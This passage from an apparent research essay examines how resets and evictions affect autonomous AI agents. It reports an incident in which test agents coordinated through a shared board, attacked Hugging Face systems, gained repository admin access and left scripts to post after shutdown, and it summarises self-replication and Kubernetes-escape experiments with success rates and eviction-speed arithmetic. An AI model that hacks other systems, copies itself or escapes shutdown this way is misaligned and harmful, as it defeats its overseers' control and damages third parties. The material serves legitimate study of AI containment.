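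Other resets came in waves, one on the evening of 9 July and two larger ones during the following night. The agents first blamed a shortage of memory, but dropped the idea when agents with plenty of memory were reset too. One agent predicted the time of the next wave and was wrong. The large waves caught them unprepared, and several agents then began to build automatic monitoring. The version that worked posted regular signals to the board, so the others could tell when a reset had happened from when the signals stopped. Wijk and colleagues counted 1,547 automatic entries for tracking resets by 13 July, in a search that covered only a few of the systems.

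A reset erased the most recent part of an agent's transcript, which suggests that the agent continued from an earlier saved point. The published account omits how far back the agent went and how much work it repeated, because OpenAI had the number of resets and their mechanism redacted. Some agents seem to have responded by saving copies of their notes on the board.

The investigators also tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. Two came from periods that a reset had erased from the agent's transcript. If the agent's context was reset to the same point, the agent would not have remembered posting a message that everyone else could still read. An agent that forgets a payment after a restore has the same problem, but it is usually more serious.

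Wijk and colleagues estimate that, because of resets, the transcripts are missing 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. This estimate doesn't measure how much work the agents had to repeat. If they had to repeat all of the missing work, an 8-hour job would have taken about 15 to 20 minutes longer. That would be a small loss, much closer to the earlier example of an agent with frequent checkpoints than to the one that had to start over.

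### When agents stopped for good

Each agent's run ended when it had used up its fixed budget. Some agents that had nearly run out volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances but would produce information for the rest. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left. Some volunteers left scripts that could post to the board after the agents shut down.

One volunteer agreed to end its run early even though it still had a very large budget. It believed it had already spoiled its chance of a pass, and reasoned that "Our own utility maybe already near zero." When a group shares its findings, losing a member can do little harm or even help, as long as the findings get out first. Evicting such an agent without notice would harm the group more than letting it finish, because it might not have posted its latest results.

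At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including every central coordinator of the Hugging Face attack that the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents came from two batches with different start times, which makes it unlikely that they all ran out of budget together. They suspect that an outside process killed the agents, but don't know which one or why.

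Activity then fell sharply. This is the best evidence from the incident that stopping agents disrupts their work even when their shared notes survive. But the attack had also failed to achieve the agents' goal, which Wijk and colleagues give as a second reason for the decline. The newcomer that had organised many of the others had already stopped focusing on Hugging Face. One event can't show how much of the fall came from losing the coordinators and how much from the attack's failure.

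The surviving agents also kept making progress. On 13 July, they gained administrator access to the internal repository and began signing their messages cryptographically, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. The board survived whatever stopped the first group, so a later group of agents was able to find it, learn from it and adopt the signatures.

OpenAI had already erased the store itself on 6 July, when it replaced the repository with a fresh one after heavy use by earlier agents caused an outage. This deleted an earlier message board. New agents started running on the evening of 7 July. Less than a day later, by 17:00 UTC on 8 July, some had invented another board and were exchanging messages again.

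The new agents took longer to regain the earlier agents' access. The earlier agents had gained administrator access to the repository by 26 June, and the new ones did not regain it until 13 July, six days after OpenAI restarted its experiments. The delay probably came partly from OpenAI's repairs to the repository and partly from the new agents working on other things. The loss of the old messages may also have contributed, but the incident doesn't show how much.

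Hugging Face's response on 13 July was more like an ordinary hostile eviction. It locked the remaining agents out of its systems and asked the cloud company Modal to lock them out of a machine they had been using. One agent found that an access token had expired and decided to wait. Another thought the service might be under maintenance or overloaded, and also waited. A third recognised that its credential no longer worked and told the others that this line of work was no longer viable. These are only three examples, but they suggest that defenders benefit when an agent mistakes a lockout for an outage, because it may waste hours waiting for access that will never return.

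### Do copies inherit the session?

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran more than 1,000 trials in the hacking and copying experiments described earlier. In each trial, an agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its harness there, and get the copy to answer requests. Each server had one simple weakness and no other defences, and the agents had explicit instructions to make the copies.

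| Agent | Model it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The success rate in the Opus family rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Opus 4 (May 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

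The copies seem to have inherited no session history. Air and colleagues define copying as transferring the prompt, the weights and the harness. In their longest demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. At each step, it copied those three things and started a new instance, which began again from the original prompt. In another set of trials, the researchers saved the disk of a machine that had received a successful copy and used it as the next starting point. Files left on the disk carried over, but the new agent again started with a fresh prompt.

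A copy in these experiments is therefore a new agent with the same instructions, not a continuation of the old one. It didn't need the old agent's memory, because its job was to do the same thing to the next server, which the researchers had given the same name at every step. If the old machine disappears after the copy is running, the new agent loses nothing it was going to use. Self-copying of this kind is therefore more like mining than a long software project. In some runs, the agents downloaded the weights, the largest file, from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the old machine.

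Passing a task between agents still caused trouble within a single attempt. The open models used one agent to break in and a second, with an empty context, to do the copying, because the whole job could exceed one agent's context window. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15, and that agent found the model files in 12. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, started the second agent in 27 of the 28 runs where it gained full control, and that agent found the files every time, with the login details and a short objective as a sufficient handoff.

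The chain across four machines took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. This gives a rough idea of how fast evictions would have to be to stop such copying. Suppose that each copy keeps attacking new servers, one at a time, and that evictions come at random, every M minutes on average. The chance of finishing a given attempt before eviction is p = e^(−54/M). If a finished attempt succeeds with probability s, a copy produces on average

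s × p/(1 − p)

new copies before it is evicted. The number of copies shrinks when this is below one. For Qwen3.6-27B, with s at 33%, that happens if the average copy survives for less than about 3.1 hours. A model that succeeded 81% of the time would have to lose its machines every hour and a half.

Few defenders work that fast. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. But the researchers' agents knew where each target was, and every target had a suitable graphics processor. The researchers think finding such servers would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. If an agent needed a day to find each one, the first break-even time would be about 87 hours instead of 3.1, so slower evictions would be enough.

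### An agent that knows its service is shrinking

The Palisade experiments had no defender, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a simple one. Its agents, built at Shanghai AI Laboratory, ran as a service on a Kubernetes cluster, where an automatic process kept reducing the number of running instances. The prompt told the agent to keep its service available and warned that the cluster might remove instances to save resources.

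An agent could respond by asking for more instances in the same deployment, the group of instances that Kubernetes manages together. This helped only briefly because the process kept shrinking that deployment. To succeed, the agent had to create a separate deployment that the process was not shrinking.

Liu and colleagues tested 21 versions of models, none released after May 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70% of runs without extended thinking, a mode that lets it reason at length before acting, and in 40% with it. DeepSeek-V3 escaped in 50% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in 20% each, and one version of Qwen3-32B in 10%. The remaining 14 of the 21 versions never escaped. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten runs per version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

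In most failures, the agent did manage to copy itself. Mistral Small launched new instances in every run and Qwen2.5-72B did so in 80% of runs, but neither ever escaped. In one run, the Qwen model requested nine instances, detected that the number had fallen, and requested nine again. These agents didn't separate their copies, so the same process could remove them all, as with several copies under one cloud account.

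Agents also failed to notice when they had succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a working replacement, saw that the original deployment was still shrinking, and created another. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to expand beyond three instances in 80% of its runs, although it rarely escaped. An agent that behaved like this outside a test would waste money and make itself easier to spot.

The scenario tests whether an agent can recognise a repeated eviction and avoid its cause. It doesn't measure what the agent loses, because each new instance started from the same software image and Liu and colleagues scored only whether the service survived. The agent was also still running when it created its replacement. It had been told to keep the service available, so a successful escape shows that a model could follow that instruction but doesn't show that it had a drive to survive.

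### Holding out against a determined defender

Staying in place was a weak point in earlier tests as well. RepliBench, a set of tests published by Black and colleagues in 2025, divided self-replication into obtaining resources, stealing weights, installing them on new machines and persisting there. Models did well on many of the parts but struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If the attempts are independent, an even chance over ten means about a 7% chance on each. An agent that a defender is trying to remove may not get ten attempts.

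METR's Frontier Risk Report concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The July incident does not overturn that judgement. The agents ran for days on machines that OpenAI was deliberately giving them, without hiding from a concerted search, and one event on 12 July stopped all the main coordinators. This is what we would expect, on METR's view, of agents that depend on a single company's computers. But these agents also broke into another company's systems and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own. Both abilities would help an agent find machines its developer didn't control.

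### What a direct test would measure

None of these cases compares the same agents with and without eviction, so they can't show how much eviction slows an agent. A direct test would put agents and a cryptominer on the same eviction schedule and compare each with an uninterrupted run. A simple measure is the agent's slowdown (its job time with evictions divided by its time without them) divided by the miner's slowdown. In the earlier example of an 8-hour job with an eviction every 4 hours, that ratio is 3.2 for an agent that saves nothing and 1.01 for one that saves every 3 minutes. The test would show where real agents fall between those figures, or whether they do worse than calculated.

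The result would depend on what the tester takes away, so the test needs several conditions.

| What the agent loses | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| The machine, with two minutes' notice | How well recovery works after a routine preemption |
| The machine, without notice | How much the agent depends on last-minute saving |
| The machine and the durable store | How much work it can reconstruct |
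| The machine, its accounts and its keys | How long it takes to find another place to run |
| Several copies, all at once or one at a time | Whether the copies can replace one another |

Crab's preemption test gave 60 seconds' notice and left network storage intact, which is close to the easiest condition. Testing the harder conditions requires a tester who also acts against the agent's accounts and storage. The test should also record whether the harness restarted the agent automatically or the agent had arranged its own restart, since only the second would help the agent if the defender had removed the harness.

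The finishing time alone would hide important differences. An agent might finish quickly after an eviction because it skipped a step, or it might repeat a payment on the way. Testers would therefore need to measure these separately:

- the time until the agent is running again, and the further time until it does something useful that it had not done before;
- how much work it repeats, and how much it gets wrong because its notes or files are out of date;
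- how many outside actions it duplicates or forgets;
- what it spends on replacement machines and on rereading its context.

The jobs should include some whose progress is stored mainly in files, such as repairing code, and some that depend on running servers or on other people. A simulated shop with customers, payments and deadlines would show losses that a coding task can't. Each job should run at several eviction rates, because the difference between agents with and without checkpoints grows quickly as evictions become more frequent.

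Such a test would be expensive but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the completion rate from 60% to 40%, testers would need roughly 95 runs in each condition. For an 8-hour job, that is at least 760 hours of agent time per condition. They could start with shorter jobs and proportionally more frequent evictions, although shorter jobs would produce less context and fewer unfinished commitments.

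The agents would also need an incentive and the tools to return after an eviction, which makes the test risky. The machines, accounts and payments should be simulated or under the tester's control, with no shared service connecting the sandboxes. OpenAI's agents found one another through such a service, a software repository that the company's engineers had provided for installing packages.
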